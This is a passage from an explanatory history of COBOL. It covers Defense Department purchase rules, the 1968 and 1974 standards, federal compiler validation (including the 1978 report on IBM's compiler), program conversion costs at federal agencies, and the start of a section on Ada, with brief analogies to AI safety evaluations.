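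An AI developer would make a similar comparison if a government bought only models that met a safety specification. L would probably be smaller than it was for COBOL, because a common test can make models easier to compare but does not by itself let a customer replace one with another.

### From the department's rule to a federal standard

COBOL kept changing in the rule's early years. CODASYL revised it three times in five years, so a manufacturer could reasonably ask which version it had to supply. A formal standard would settle that question, but the government also needed the authority to apply one to all its agencies.

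Congress provided much of that authority in the Brooks Act of 1965, which set separate rules for federal computer purchases. It put the General Services Administration in charge of purchasing, the Bureau of the Budget in charge of policy, and the Commerce Department in charge of technical standards. The National Bureau of Standards was part of the Commerce Department, so its staff could now prepare a standard that purchasing officials elsewhere in the government would apply. Central control came slowly. In 1971 agencies were still acquiring most of their software separately, and some bought programs that another agency already had.

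The national standard took longer to produce than the language itself. Task group X3.4.4 of Committee X3 began work in January 1963 with Howard Bromberg as chairman. It recognised CODASYL's maintenance committee as responsible for developing COBOL, and limited itself to deciding which parts of the language should become standard. The group surveyed the features of existing and planned compilers and wrote test problems. Sammet explained that it chose features by considering how widely manufacturers had implemented them, what users wanted, and whether the benefits justified the cost. The standard therefore followed, to a considerable extent, what manufacturers had already built.

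The group at first expected to define one subset of COBOL. By March 1964 it preferred several levels, so that small computers could have a standard compiler too. The proposal divided the language into a nucleus and eight modules for tasks such as sorting and handling tables. Most of these had two or three levels. Committee X3 voted on the proposal from July 1967 to July 1968 and moved the random-processing module to an appendix. The standard received official approval in August 1968.

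A minimum standard compiler could be very basic. It had to add, subtract, multiply and divide, handle simple tables, and read and write files in sequence. It did not need the COMPUTE statement for formulas. It could also leave out sorting and report writing, because the lowest level of those modules was empty. Multiplying the number of levels in each module of the proposal, excluding random processing, gives 2,916 permitted combinations. Manufacturers would not have built nearly that many, but a purchasing officer who asked only for "standard COBOL" might get much less than the agency's programs needed.

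Levels also made it cheaper to comply. The manufacturer of a small machine could meet the minimum and add other modules when customers asked for them. This brought more companies within the standard, but buyers had to check that a new computer supported all the modules their programs used.

The government adopted the national standard in 1972 as FIPS 21, one of its Federal Information Processing Standards. The Defense Department had begun to demand COBOL at least ten years earlier. That was at least six years before there was a national standard, so the department got compilers long before the language had a settled definition.

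### Was the buyer's pressure decisive?

By 1969 virtually every computer manufacturer and most independent software companies had implemented COBOL. Sammet thought they did so partly because they wanted a commercial language for their customers, but more because the government pressured them. Her opinion carries some weight, because she had represented one manufacturer on the COBOL committee and then gone to work for another, IBM. But she was generalizing about many companies, and not all of them needed the same pressure.

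RCA and Univac wanted to weaken IBM and had begun their compilers early, so they would probably have supplied COBOL anyway. That motive cannot explain why IBM supplied it, and Grad's account points directly to the Defense Department. Under the formula, a plausible reason is that IBM had enough locked-in customers to make COBOL otherwise unattractive, but also had a good deal of government business to lose.

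Customers were also asking for better programming languages. Katz said in October 1959 that a prospective customer would not consider a machine that came without a full set of programming aids, including an English-language compiler for business. But IBM could have met this demand with Comtran, and Honeywell with FACT. There is less evidence that private customers insisted on a language common to all manufacturers. DuPont and US Steel did join the committee that maintained COBOL, and G. M. Dillon of DuPont co-chaired the group that revised it in 1961. But these were large companies with their own computer staff, and smaller customers may have cared less about a common language.

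COBOL also benefited from arriving early. Fletcher Jones of Computer Sciences Corporation said in 1963 that it had entered "a near vacuum, where hardly anyone was committed" to a particular data processing language. ALGOL had to compete with Fortran, and customers with many Fortran programs could not justify the cost of converting them to a language that most were not sure was better. Manufacturers saw little demand for ALGOL and treated it as a luxury, which kept demand low. Jones also said that COBOL benefited from "government edict" and that ALGOL did not. The two languages differed in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which advantage mattered more.

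Kilner found that COBOL gained acceptance more slowly in Britain, where most manufacturers had until recently concentrated on their own languages. Only one British manufacturer, ICT, ignored the British Computer Society's advice against COBOL. Kilner thought the Defense Department's attitude had certainly helped COBOL in the United States, but she also attributed the British delay to distance from the people writing the specification, heavy investment in existing equipment, and a shortage of the tape units that COBOL assumed. In her 1978 history, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, Sammet added that the designers had intended COBOL for use only in the United States. The British case is consistent with a strong effect from the purchase rule, but any of these other differences could also have slowed COBOL.

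Fortran is a better guide to what might have happened without the department, because it had spread from IBM to other manufacturers. In January 1963, Haverty and Patrick named it as the most widespread language in use on many types of computer. Business users would probably have got a widely shared language in the same way, and IBM's Comtran was the most likely candidate. IBM's rivals would have resisted it, perhaps by backing COBOL, and customers might have had to choose between the two for years. COBOL compilers would probably have existed without the department's pressure, but that pressure seems to have been decisive in getting IBM to abandon Comtran, the main alternative, by the end of 1962.

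## How did the government check that a compiler followed the standard?

When the Defense Department began to require COBOL, it had no good way to tell whether a manufacturer had supplied COBOL or something rather different, as with General Electric's GECOM. Reading the manual did not help much, because a manual describes what the compiler should do. To find out what it actually does, the buyer has to run a conformance test, which involves compiling and running programs whose correct answers are already known and comparing the results with those answers.

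Without such a test, a manufacturer could save money by leaving out whatever was hard to implement and still sell to the government. *Programming Language Standards*, a 1977 paper by Baird and Oliver from the Navy office that ran the later tests, says that compiler makers before 1968 broke CODASYL's rules "at will". The paper's explanation is that CODASYL changed the specification many times a year, so few companies wanted to keep up with it. The national standard of 1968 gave testers a text that stayed the same for a few years.

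### From test problems to a federal service

The task group that prepared the 1968 standard had already written some test problems. The Air Force issued a contract for a full testing system in April 1967, and a San Francisco company, Information Management, built it between August 1967 and January 1969. The *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970), from the Electronic Systems Division, the Air Force command that paid for the work, explains how the system operated.

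The system kept a tape file of small tests, each for one feature of the language. A test set up some data, carried out a COBOL statement, and handed the actual and expected results to a common routine that compared them. A simplified test of multiplication, using the figures from the payroll program, might look like this:

```
MULTIPLY-TEST.
    MOVE 40 TO HOURS.
    MOVE 2.50 TO RATE.
    MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS.
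    IF GROSS IS EQUAL TO 100.00
        PERFORM PASS-ROUTINE
    ELSE
        PERFORM FAIL-ROUTINE.
```

The tester named the computer and the parts of COBOL to test. A selection program then picked the tests, added the environment division entries for that machine, and wrote out complete COBOL programs. The file came with entries for five computers, made by Burroughs, Control Data, General Electric, IBM and Univac.

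Information Management wrote the tests from the standard alone, so a fully standard compiler would run them unchanged. The manual described current compilers as "far from standard", so testers could drop the tests for features that a compiler lacked and delete statements that it rejected. They had to count those deletions in the final verdict along with any wrong answers. Otherwise a tester could have removed everything a poor compiler could not do and reported no failures.

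The tests covered only a sample of the language, because trying every statement with every combination of data would have required far too many tests. They contained no deliberately incorrect statements, because a program with several errors might stop without showing which one was responsible. The tests could therefore show that a compiler accepted correct programs, but not that it rejected faulty ones. They also did not measure efficiency, so a compiler as slow as those of 1962 could have passed.

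The Navy built its own tests at about the same time. Grace Hopper, who by then led the Navy Programming Languages Group, directed the first working set. The December 1969 version had 55 programs, or about 18,000 punched cards, and could test the full standard. A year later the office of the Secretary of Defense asked the Navy to combine the best parts of the two systems for the whole department. The department had been demanding COBOL for at least five years before either system existed.

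The National Bureau of Standards later gave the Defense Department the job of testing compilers for the whole government. The Navy did this work through a new office, the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service. The General Services Administration then issued a regulation requiring every compiler entering the government's inventory to go through validation, the official name for the conformance test. Baird and Oliver wrote that COBOL compilers were the first category of software subject to such a check.

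### Four levels and a duty to warn

By 1978 the service was testing compilers against the 1974 revision of the national standard, which the government had adopted as FIPS 21-1. The national standard defined only a minimum language and a full one. The government added two levels in between, for computers that could handle more than the minimum but not the full language. To conform, a compiler had to include everything in at least one level.

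| Part of COBOL | Low | Low-Intermediate | High-Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus (basic statements) | Basic | Basic | Full | Full |
| Tables | Basic | Basic | Full | Full |
| Sequential files | Basic | Basic | Full | Full |
| Relative files | – | Basic | Full | Full |
| Indexed files | – | – | – | Full |
| Sorting and merging | – | – | Basic | Full |
| Segmentation | – | Basic | Basic | Full |
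| Library | – | Basic | Basic | Full |
| Debugging | – | Basic | Full | Full |
| Calls between programs | – | Basic | Full | Full |
| Communication with terminals | – | – | Full | Full |
| Report writing | – | – | – | – |

A program reads a sequential file from beginning to end. It can go straight to a record in a relative file by using the record's number, or in an indexed file by using a key such as an employee number. Segmentation splits a large program so that it can run in a small amount of memory.

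The modules of the 1968 standard had allowed thousands of combinations, but with the federal levels a purchasing officer could ask for one of four. A manufacturer could still add features from a higher level or its own, and a program that used them might not run on another compiler of the same level.

The government required compilers to let a programmer choose a federal level and to flag every statement that went beyond it. Each warning had to give the line number and either the level that supported the statement or a note that it was not standard COBOL. Manufacturers could go on adding features, and agencies could decide whether to let their programmers use them. The arrangement depended on compilers giving the right warnings and managers acting on them.

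### How the service tested IBM's compiler

The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service tested Release 2.1 of IBM's OS/VS COBOL at the High level on a System/370 Model 168. Its *Validation Summary Report* (1978) on that compiler is number 295, dated 13 April. Its *Validation Summary Report* (1978) on a Control Data compiler is number 275, dated 6 January. If the reports were numbered in order, the service was producing one roughly every five days.

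A preparation program first adapted the test programs, called audit routines, to the machine, for example by filling in IBM's names for tape and disk files. The testers then compiled and ran each routine, which contained many small tests and printed a report of which ones the compiler passed or failed. If the compiler rejected a statement or the program stopped abnormally, they deleted the test containing that code and repeated the run, so that one failure did not hide the results of the other tests.

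The testers also ran the routines with the compiler's optimisation feature switched on to see whether it changed any results, and it did not. Three more routines checked whether data could move between systems. They read tapes that another computer had written in ASCII, a standard character code, and produced two tapes that another computer then read correctly. The IBM installation had no equipment for ASCII punched cards, so the testers put that data on tape too.

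The staff used the listings to write a report that went through the standard element by element and described each fault beside the relevant element. They listed each problem once, even if it came up in several routines.

### What the testers found

The detailed pages of the report describe 32 discrepancies:

| Part of COBOL | Wrong result | Missing warning | False warning | Wrongly worded warning | Total |
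|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Relative files | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Indexed files | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Debugging | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Communication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **27** | **3** | **1** | **32** |

The wrong result came from NC105, the fifth routine for the basic level of the nucleus. One of its tests used the statement MOVE ALL 'ABC123', which repeats the text as often as necessary to fill an item, in this case a number with two digits before the decimal point and three after. The test expected 23.000, but the program stored 00.000. The compiler had issued a message that text should not go into a number field and that it was substituting zero. A second test of the same feature gave 0.00 instead of 2.00.

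Few payroll programs copy letters into a number, so this fault probably affected hardly anyone. All the other routines that tested the language itself, rather than the warnings, ran without error. IBM had once hoped to sell Comtran instead of COBOL, but by 1978 it had implemented nearly everything in the full standard that the service could test.

The indexed file discrepancies mattered more for portability. The table of levels shows that only High compilers had to support indexed files. Suppose an agency plans to run a program on a smaller computer with a High-Intermediate compiler, and sets the IBM compiler to warn about anything beyond that level. If the program includes an OPEN statement for an indexed file, IBM's compiler gives no warning, and the program works. The agency discovers the problem only when it moves the program to the smaller computer, whose compiler may not support indexed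 files. The same thing would happen with READ, WRITE, REWRITE and CLOSE.

The false warnings might lead a programmer to rewrite something that was already portable. IBM's compiler, for instance, flagged a statement that opened several relative files, although the Low-Intermediate level allowed this. The last discrepancy was that the message named the level the programmer had chosen instead of the level that supported the statement.

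Missing warnings suited a manufacturer that wanted to keep its customers, but the report gives no evidence that IBM left them out on purpose, and other companies got the warnings wrong too. Michael Shapiro headed the project for a COBOL compiler at NCR, formerly National Cash Register, that was among the first to go through federal testing against the 1974 standard. Writing from memory many years later, Shapiro (1992) recalled in *COBOL compilers* that the testers found only four problems. Two were incorrect level warnings, and two were questions of interpretation about input and output at the operator's console. The gap between NCR's four problems and IBM's 32 is weak evidence of which compiler was better at running programs, because 31 of IBM's discrepancies were faults in its warnings.

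### What a good result left open

The findings in the service's report on IBM applied only to the named compiler version, operating system release and computer, and the service called them "necessarily discretionary and judgmental". Manufacturers changed their compilers and system software several times a year, so a report could soon be out of date, as an evaluation of an AI model can be once the developer updates it. Even the tested version might produce programs that departed from the standard if it was run with a compiler option that the testers had not used.

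The service did not test manufacturers' extensions. It also left out the communication module, although the High level required it. The standards committee had received many requests to interpret that module, and the service had lacked the facilities to check its own test programs for it. A compiler could therefore pass at the High level without any test of its communication module.

The tests also had a gap in arithmetic, which was more surprising for a business language. In September 1976 the National Bureau of Standards published a ruling that the size of an intermediate result in a formula, such as one in a COMPUTE statement, was implementor-defined, meaning that the standard let each manufacturer decide it. This left no single correct answer to test for, so the service removed every COMPUTE statement and every IF statement that contained a formula from its routines.

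This was the old problem of a pay cheque coming out a cent short because compilers kept different numbers of decimal places. Two compilers that differed this way could both pass the federal test, and the ruling meant for agencies, in effect, that neither manufacturer was at fault. A careful programmer could avoid the problem by using ADD, SUBTRACT, MULTIPLY and DIVIDE, which stayed in the tests, and storing the result of each step in an item of a stated size.

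The 1974 standard also let manufacturers partly define the form of 14 elements and the effect of ten. Most of the first group were harmless, such as the name of the computer or of a tape file, and belonged in the environment division, where programmers expected to make changes. The second group included the order in which a computer sorted letters and digits, the way it stored certain numbers, and the number of places it carried in a formula. These differences could change a program's output without producing an error message. Better testing would not have removed them, because the manufacturers had never agreed on the right output.

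### Could an agency buy a compiler with known errors?

The General Services Administration's regulation required manufacturers to have their compilers tested and to correct any deviations from the standard within 12 months, but it did not ban sales in the meantime. An agency could therefore buy IBM's Release 2.1 with all 32 discrepancies, as long as IBM corrected them by the deadline.

*Programming Languages and Database Language SQL Validated Processor List* (Kailey, 1991) describes how the system worked in its later years. Kailey edited the list for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. A compiler stayed on the list if it had been officially tested in the past 12 months and no longer had any of the errors from its previous test. One column showed which compilers had known nonconformities. In April 1991 these compilers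 included products from Bull, Control Data and Harris, and IBM's VS COBOL II for its 3090 mainframes.

Some tenders allowed a manufacturer to offer an untested compiler if it could show a letter from NIST scheduling the test. A manufacturer could also list other computers that ran its compiler, after certifying that the compiler got the same test results on them. NIST could ask for evidence but did not have to repeat the tests.

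The rule about errors gave a manufacturer another year to correct any new errors found in the latest test. In principle, a company could therefore fix its old errors, introduce new ones with each release, and stay on the list indefinitely. The government was stricter about Ada, the Defense Department's later language, whose compilers had to pass every applicable test to receive a certificate.

The government's form for COBOL certificates in the 1980s followed the same reasoning. The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986) states that no errors from a previous validation still appear, and that the compiler "therefore" conforms to the federal standard. This does not follow, because the latest test may have found new errors. The certificate also covered any later releases during its term of about a year, whereas the Navy's report in 1978 had applied to a single version.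 The agency filled in this COBOL form for what appears to be Cray's Fortran compiler, which suggests that it did not check the form closely.

The leniency still made practical sense. If the government had insisted on perfect compilers, agencies could have lost access to IBM's over some missing warnings and a strange use of MOVE. The 12-month limit gave the manufacturer a reason to fix the faults while agencies kept working. If it didn't, NIST would take the compiler off the list, and an agency could reject the manufacturer's bid. The government also sold the test programs on tape, so a manufacturer could run them before the official test and fix what failed. This helped users when the fix corrected the underlying fault. Because the tests were only a sample, a clean result was weaker evidence about the features they did not cover.

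NIST could waive the yearly retest if the last test had found no errors, the manufacturer certified that it had not changed the compiler, and no new version of the tests had come out. The waiver made an error-free compiler cheaper to keep on the market than one with errors.

### The end of federal testing

The government rewrote its tests each time the standard changed. The *COBOL 85 Compiler Validation System (CCVS 85) User Guide* (1986) describes the version for the 1985 standard. In April 1997 NIST said it was considering ending COBOL testing on 30 September that year. Its new Information Technology Laboratory wanted to develop tests for emerging technologies rather than run testing services for established ones.

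After receiving comments, NIST delayed the end of its validation services. Its *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997), published in October, gave private companies and other agencies until 30 September 1998 to set up their own services. Private services were ready sooner, and NIST ended its own on 7 June 1998, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998).

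Some people think the loss of the federal tests contributed to the poor support for COBOL 2002, the next full revision of the standard. Compiler makers adopted that revision piecemeal. Micro Focus' *Significant Changes in Behavior or Usage*, for example, describes a setting with two levels of COBOL 2002 features, each made up of those the company had added by the time of a given product.

The claim is plausible, but direct evidence for it is hard to find. The tests remained available after 1998 because NIST distributed them free of charge. But they covered the 1985 standard, and the features added in COBOL 2002 would have needed new ones. The government had written new tests after the 1974 and 1985 revisions, but by 2002 NIST had stopped testing compilers. Manufacturers also no longer had a federal tester giving them 12 months to correct omissions.

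Lack of demand could explain the poor support just as well. A company whose payroll program already worked had little reason to ask for new features, and manufacturers had little reason to supply them unless a large buyer insisted. In an undated manual, Micro Focus still tells customers that its compiler meets the requirements of the federal tests, but only for the 1974 and 1985 versions of the language.

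## Did COBOL make programs portable and conversion cheaper?

COBOL made conversion cheaper for agencies that kept to the standard language. Most did not, and those that did still had to convert their data and the instructions they gave the operating system. The evidence comes from federal surveys and audits between 1976 and 1983. None compared similar programs with and without COBOL, so the evidence shows why conversion was expensive more clearly than how much COBOL saved.

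### The federal bill for conversion

In *Millions in Savings Possible in Converting Programs from One Computer to Another* (1977), Elmer Staats, the head of the GAO, estimated that converting federal programs cost more than $450 million a year. His staff could find no good accounts of conversion costs, so they started from the $6 billion a year that agencies spent on software and assumed that half of it went on maintaining and converting existing programs. A computer typically lasted seven years, and an installation took about one year to convert to the next, so the staff attributed one-seventh of that $3 billion, a little under $430 million, to conversion. They then added $25 million for adapting programs borrowed from other installations.

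This method assumes that an installation does no ordinary maintenance in the year it converts. If half of that year's money still went to maintenance, the total would drop to about $240 million. Staats admitted that the estimate relied on many approximations, but several consultants had arrived at similar figures.

The GAO also thought that agencies could save over $100 million of this each year, a figure based on an average of opinions. The 2,005 programmers and 465 supervisors it questioned at 43 installations believed that better methods would save more than 40 per cent. Software experts' estimates averaged 24 per cent, and the GAO used this lower figure because the experts had broader experience.

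Staats gave several causes for the high costs. Installations changed computers so rarely that few of their staff knew how to convert programs. The programs were often badly written and documented, and they used features that only one manufacturer supported. Agencies also lacked software tools that could have done some of the routine work. He recommended a federal conversion centre and stricter use of standards, and suggested that the government might make manufacturers sell it compilers that accepted only the standard language. The head of the General Services Administration replied that non-standard features often had short-term advantages, but the GAO's experts thought people overrated those advantages.

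The $450 million covers programs in every language, so it cannot show the cost of converting COBOL programs alone. Many of the programs were in assembly language, which uses short codes for a particular computer's own instructions and so ties a program to that computer.

GAO's *The Federal Information Processing Standards Program* (1978) described agencies that did not make full use of existing standards and had become locked into their suppliers. The GAO blamed, among other things, vague enforcement and a lack of procedures to check compliance. The government tested COBOL compilers but not the agencies' own programs, which could be full of non-standard statements.

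### How much federal COBOL was standard?

Deutsch (1976), in *Appraisal of Federal Government Cobol Standards and Software Management*, surveyed a random sample of 190 federal computer installations for the National Bureau of Standards. He received 137 usable replies and warned that this was too few to represent the government as a whole. On average, installations that used COBOL had written 70 per cent of their programs in it.

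Installations varied a great deal in how closely they followed the standard. Of the 99 that answered this question, 42 said that more than nine-tenths of their COBOL programs used only standard COBOL, and 25 said that none did. The average share was about 55 per cent. Only 15 of 105 installations prohibited extensions, which are features that manufacturers added to the standard language. Another 32 allowed limited use, 16 allowed them freely, and 34 had no policy.

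A later estimate was much lower. Fiorello and Cugini (1983) reported in *Cost-Benefit Impact Study on the Adoption of the Draft Proposed Revised X3.23* that only 5 to 10 per cent of the government's 250,000 to 300,000 COBOL programs fully conformed to the 1974 standard. Part of the gap is probably due to older programs, which could have followed the 1968 standard without meeting the 1974 one. Managers may also have overestimated their compliance. Of the 102 installations that told Deutsch how they identified non-standard features, only 12 had compilers flag them automatically, and 35 relied at least partly on word of mouth.

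Deutsch also asked what changes installations had made to COBOL programs that they sent to or received from others. Of the 71 that answered, 42 said none. This is limited evidence of portability, because the question included transfers between installations with the same make of computer, and more installations answered it than reported having transferred any programs. Among those that made changes, the most common reason was non-standard features, followed by entries in the environment division and differences in character codes.

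Programmers had good reasons to use extensions. Their managers judged them on how quickly they got a program working and how little computer time it used, and an extension could help with both. The drawback came when the installation next changed computers, seven or eight years later. By then the programmer had usually left, since the average stay at an installation was about half that long.

### Why the program did not simply run

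Suppose an agency moves its payroll program from an IBM computer to a Honeywell, and both compilers have passed the federal tests. If the program uses IBM extensions, Honeywell's compiler may reject them or interpret them slightly differently, so a programmer has to find and replace each one. If the program uses only standard statements, much less of it needs to change, but the agency still has to move everything else it depends on.

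An IBM 360 or 370 stored four characters in each fixed-length word, while a Control Data 6700 stored ten. An agency moving its employee records between these computers might therefore have to rewrite the files in a new format as well as copy them to new tapes. The National Bureau of Standards' *Conversion of Federal ADP Systems* (1980), based largely on interviews with three unnamed agencies and four conversion companies, describes how one of the agencies, Agency A, moved about 650 files in some 90 formats. A yes-or-no item that had taken up eight bits on the old computer took up a whole word on the new one.

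The agency also has to rewrite its job control statements, which tell the operating system which files a program needs and what to run next. Each manufacturer had its own language for these, and there was no standard. Agency B, which moved from IBM to Honeywell, found that Honeywell's system could not join files end to end as IBM's could. Its staff had to write software for some tasks that IBM's operating system had handled.

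Fiorello and Cugini interviewed officials at nine agencies, and almost all said the source code was among the easier things to convert. Data and job control were much harder. Most named missing documentation as their biggest problem, and one called it the problem of "portability of programs between programmers". A new programmer could tell from COBOL's English words that the program subtracted one number from another, but often not why it did so.

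Databases made conversion harder. Agency C had about 90 COBOL programs that used a database management system, software that stores and retrieves shared data. Each system had its own commands and structures. Little of the COBOL needed changing, and the agency changed it by hand, but the whole conversion took 35,000 working hours, mostly because of the database. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that COBOL programs using a database could cost ten times as much to convert as those using ordinary files.

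Even a program that gave the right answers could be too slow to use. Agency B's converted system took 10 to 15 times as long to run as the original. The Honeywell was about a third as fast as the IBM, so the conversion must have slowed the programs by a factor of three to five. One reason was that Agency B had translated its assembly-language programs into COBOL. The originals moved records in blocks of 3,000 characters, and the COBOL versions moved one character at a time.

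The Veterans Administration (VA) had similar trouble when it moved from IBM to Honeywell. Its programmers fixed most of the slow programs by rewriting them in standard COBOL, but used Honeywell's assembly language for six program modules. They documented each exception so that whoever did the next conversion could find the non-portable code. This seems a better policy than banning such code, because veterans needed their payments on time.

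### How conversion costs distorted purchases

An agency comparing bids from different manufacturers had to estimate the cost of switching, and GAO (1980) found that agencies estimated it very badly. GAO examined six competitive purchases in which an agency had changed manufacturers. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the actual costs include estimates for unfinished conversions.

| Cost | Considered when comparing bids | Actual |
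|---|---|---|
| Converting programs | 2.1 | 24.1 |
| Running old and new computers together | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| Preparing the site and installing equipment | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Training | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **56.2** |

Converting the programs accounted for only 43 per cent of the actual cost. A common language could reduce that part, and also the cost of running the old and new computers at the same time, since an agency that finishes converting sooner can give up the old one sooner. The VA had expected to convert 260 programs in 12 months, but when the GAO reviewed the project, the work was on course to take 26.

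Some agencies left out whole categories of cost, and others used poor samples. The Energy Department's research centre in Richland, Washington, used a test set of 18 programs to estimate the cost of converting about 1,000. It counted the lines that programmers had to rewrite in the test set and scaled up the result to get $366,424. Two years later it expected to pay $3.4 million. The GAO attributed the gap to agencies choosing test programs that are simple and well documented, when their everyday programs are often neither.

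Underestimating conversion costs favours new suppliers, because a low hardware price can make an expensive switch look cheap, while exaggerating those costs favours the existing supplier and makes lock-in permanent. The General Services Administration had drafted rules that required agencies to count most conversion costs, but not the cost of work they should have done anyway, such as writing missing documentation. The GAO supported these rules.

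With realistic estimates, the existing supplier would have won two of the six purchases. In a third, the new supplier was still cheaper. In the other three, the existing supplier had not bid, had been disqualified or no longer made computers. One of these was the VA's purchase, where the GAO thought the agency could have saved over $2.5 million by keeping its old computer until a planned new system was ready. Across all six, better estimates would have saved about $5.1 million, or 9 per cent of the conversion bill. Switching manufacturers could therefore be worthwhile even when conversion was expensive.

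### The cost of improving the standard

An organisation could also face conversion costs without changing computers, because each revision of COBOL could make existing programs invalid. In 1981 Travelers Insurance threatened to sue the committee preparing what became COBOL-85, because the new version was not fully compatible with the 1974 standard. The first public review of the draft drew about 2,200 comments, most of them hostile.

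Some of the changes could break working programs. The draft reserved new words for the language's own use, including OTHER, CLASS and TEST. A payroll program with a deduction called OTHER would no longer compile until a programmer renamed the deduction. But the draft also added clearer ways to mark where a statement ended and to choose between several cases, which would make new programs easier to write and old ones easier to maintain once updated.

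Fiorello and Cugini estimated for the National Bureau of Standards that the revision would bring the federal government $90.2 million in benefits over ten years and cost it $17.9 million. They calculated the benefits from the time that programmers would save:

```
Writing programs:
118,000 x $27,800 x 0.5 x 0.4 x 0.2 x 0.05 x 5.5 = $36.1 million

Maintaining programs:
118,000 x $27,800 x 0.5 x 0.6 x 0.01 x 5.5       = $54.1 million
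```

The first three numbers are the government's programmers, their average salary and the share who worked on COBOL. Of the COBOL programmers, 40 per cent wrote new programs and spent a fifth of their time coding. The new features would save 5 per cent of that coding time. The other 60 per cent maintained existing programs and would save 1 per cent of their time. The final 5.5 accounts for gradual adoption, from 10 per cent in the first year to 100 per cent in the tenth.

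The savings of 5 and 1 per cent were judgements, and Fiorello and Cugini had no data to verify them. But the benefits would still match the costs if both savings were only a fifth as large. The result depends more on how agencies would convert their old programs than on the size of these savings.

To estimate that cost, they searched 1,068 programs from 11 agencies for code that 50 incompatible changes might affect. About 80 per cent of the programs contained such code. The share fell to about 40 per cent excluding a change to the DISPLAY statement that most manufacturers' compilers already followed. They assumed that agencies would convert roughly 70 per cent of their COBOL, but only when already changing computers or modifying the programs for another reason. On their figures for the number and length of programs, the extra cost comes to only 7 or 8 cents a line.

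The revision would break even if conversion cost between 34 and 41 cents a line. Agencies could easily spend more than that if they had to convert programs just to meet the new standard, because they would also have to pay for testing and other work that the study treated as already paid for. Fiorello and Cugini thought such forced conversions were unlikely because agencies had kept their old compilers for a long time after the 1974 revision, and federal policy did not require them to rewrite working programs. Travelers had more reason to worry if its manufacturer might stop supporting the old compiler. The study's calculations did not include private companies.

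The hostile comments are a poor guide to whether the changes would do more good than harm overall. A company with millions of lines of COBOL could see what it stood to lose, while the benefits were spread thinly over programs that nobody had written yet. Still, the objections probably improved the draft. By March 1983 the committee had withdrawn five of the 55 incompatible changes on the study's list, including the removal of the ALTER statement. People who revise an AI safety test will face a similar problem, because a better test may make new results hard to compare with old ones.

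### Was conversion cheaper than it would have been?

The last column compares each conversion's cost per line with $8, the figure Staats used for the original cost of writing federal programs. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the relative cost of conversion had fallen since the 1959 survey, which put it at three-quarters of the cost of writing the programs.

| Conversion | Language of the old programs | Cost per line | Share of $8 |
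|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Crop Insurance Corporation | Standard COBOL | $0.15 | 2% |
| Agency A, 37 smaller systems | Mostly COBOL, about a third assembly | $1.50 | 19% |
| Agency B | COBOL, with 7% assembly | $3.00 | 38% |
| Agency A, main system | 36% COBOL, 64% assembly | $4.21 | 53% |

All four are below 75 per cent, but this overstates the improvement. The figures for Agencies A and B are contract prices, which leave out the cost of the agencies' own staff. At the VA, staff accounted for 62 per cent of the cost of converting programs. The $8 is a rough average, and the 1959 figure was also uncertain. Agency B may be the VA, since the two accounts are very similar.

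The Crop Insurance case is the best evidence that COBOL could do what its founders wanted. The corporation's managers did not know which computer they would get next, so they rewrote their programs in standard COBOL and designed them to be portable. When a Honeywell replaced their IBM machines in 1978, their own staff converted 232 programs, totaling 312,600 lines, in two months for $47,430, or about $200 a program. The VA, whose programs used COBOL with IBM extensions and some assembly language, spent about $17,600 a program on a similar move.

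The standard language cannot explain all of that difference. Crop Insurance had simple programs and up-to-date documentation, and the people who had written the programs were still there to convert them. The VA's programs may also have been larger, and its staff had to keep changing them during the conversion because Congress changed the law. The figure of 15 cents a line also leaves out what Crop Insurance had paid to rewrite its programs beforehand. That figure was the lowest conversion cost the GAO found, so it shows what was possible under good conditions rather than what was normal.

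Some evidence suggests that programs in other languages were harder to convert. One of the conversion companies told the National Bureau of Standards that programs in Fortran, the main scientific language, were much harder to convert than COBOL programs. The companies could also predict the cost of COBOL conversions well enough to offer fixed prices, but had very little cost data for other languages. But this is the opinion of people who specialised in COBOL, and scientific programs had their own difficulties with numerical precision.

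The government had 2,412 computers in 1965 and 8,649 in 1975, so its total spending on conversion could have grown even if each line became cheaper to convert. High spending therefore does not show that COBOL failed. Nobody measured what the same agencies would have paid to convert business programs written in assembly language or manufacturers' own languages. COBOL probably saved them a good deal on source code, since programmers could keep most of a standard program and change the rest. It reduced other conversion costs much less, and agencies lost part of the saving each time they used an extension.

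### Why COBOL lasted

By the early 1980s COBOL, which its designers had meant as a stopgap, accounted for more than half of all federal application programs. The average program was only about six years old, and Fiorello and Cugini assumed that agencies discarded about 15 per cent of them each year. At that rate, fewer than 500 of 300,000 programs would survive for 40 years. The language far outlasted the typical program because organisations already had COBOL compilers and trained staff, so they kept writing new programs in it.

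COBOL succeeded for the people who wanted business programs to outlive the computers they first ran on. An owner could replace the hardware and keep the program, and a programmer who knew COBOL could work for almost any large employer. But it also let organisations put off replacing old systems while the people who understood them left. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the pandemic had sharply increased unemployment claims and the state still relied on old systems written in the language.

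## Why did later federal mandates for Ada and open networking fall short?

The Defense Department's purchase rule worked for COBOL, but one success does not show that a large buyer is enough to establish a standard. The federal government used its buying power in much the same way twice more. In the 1980s the department ordered its projects to use Ada, a programming language it had created for itself. In 1990 the government began requiring every agency to buy networking products that followed a common set of standards called GOSIP. Both rules were stricter on paper than the one for COBOL, and the government had dropped both by 1997.

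### Why the department wanted its own language

COBOL suited payrolls and stock control, but the Defense Department also needed software for embedded computers, which sit inside larger systems such as missiles and aircraft. By 1973, embedded systems accounted for more than half of its software costs. Nobody made a thorough count of the languages in use across the department. GAO's *Programming Language* (1989) gives a figure of over 300, while the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a study requested by the Pentagon, gives at least 450, including dialects. Each language needed its own compilers and trained staff, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it, so the department was again locked in, this time to software contractors.

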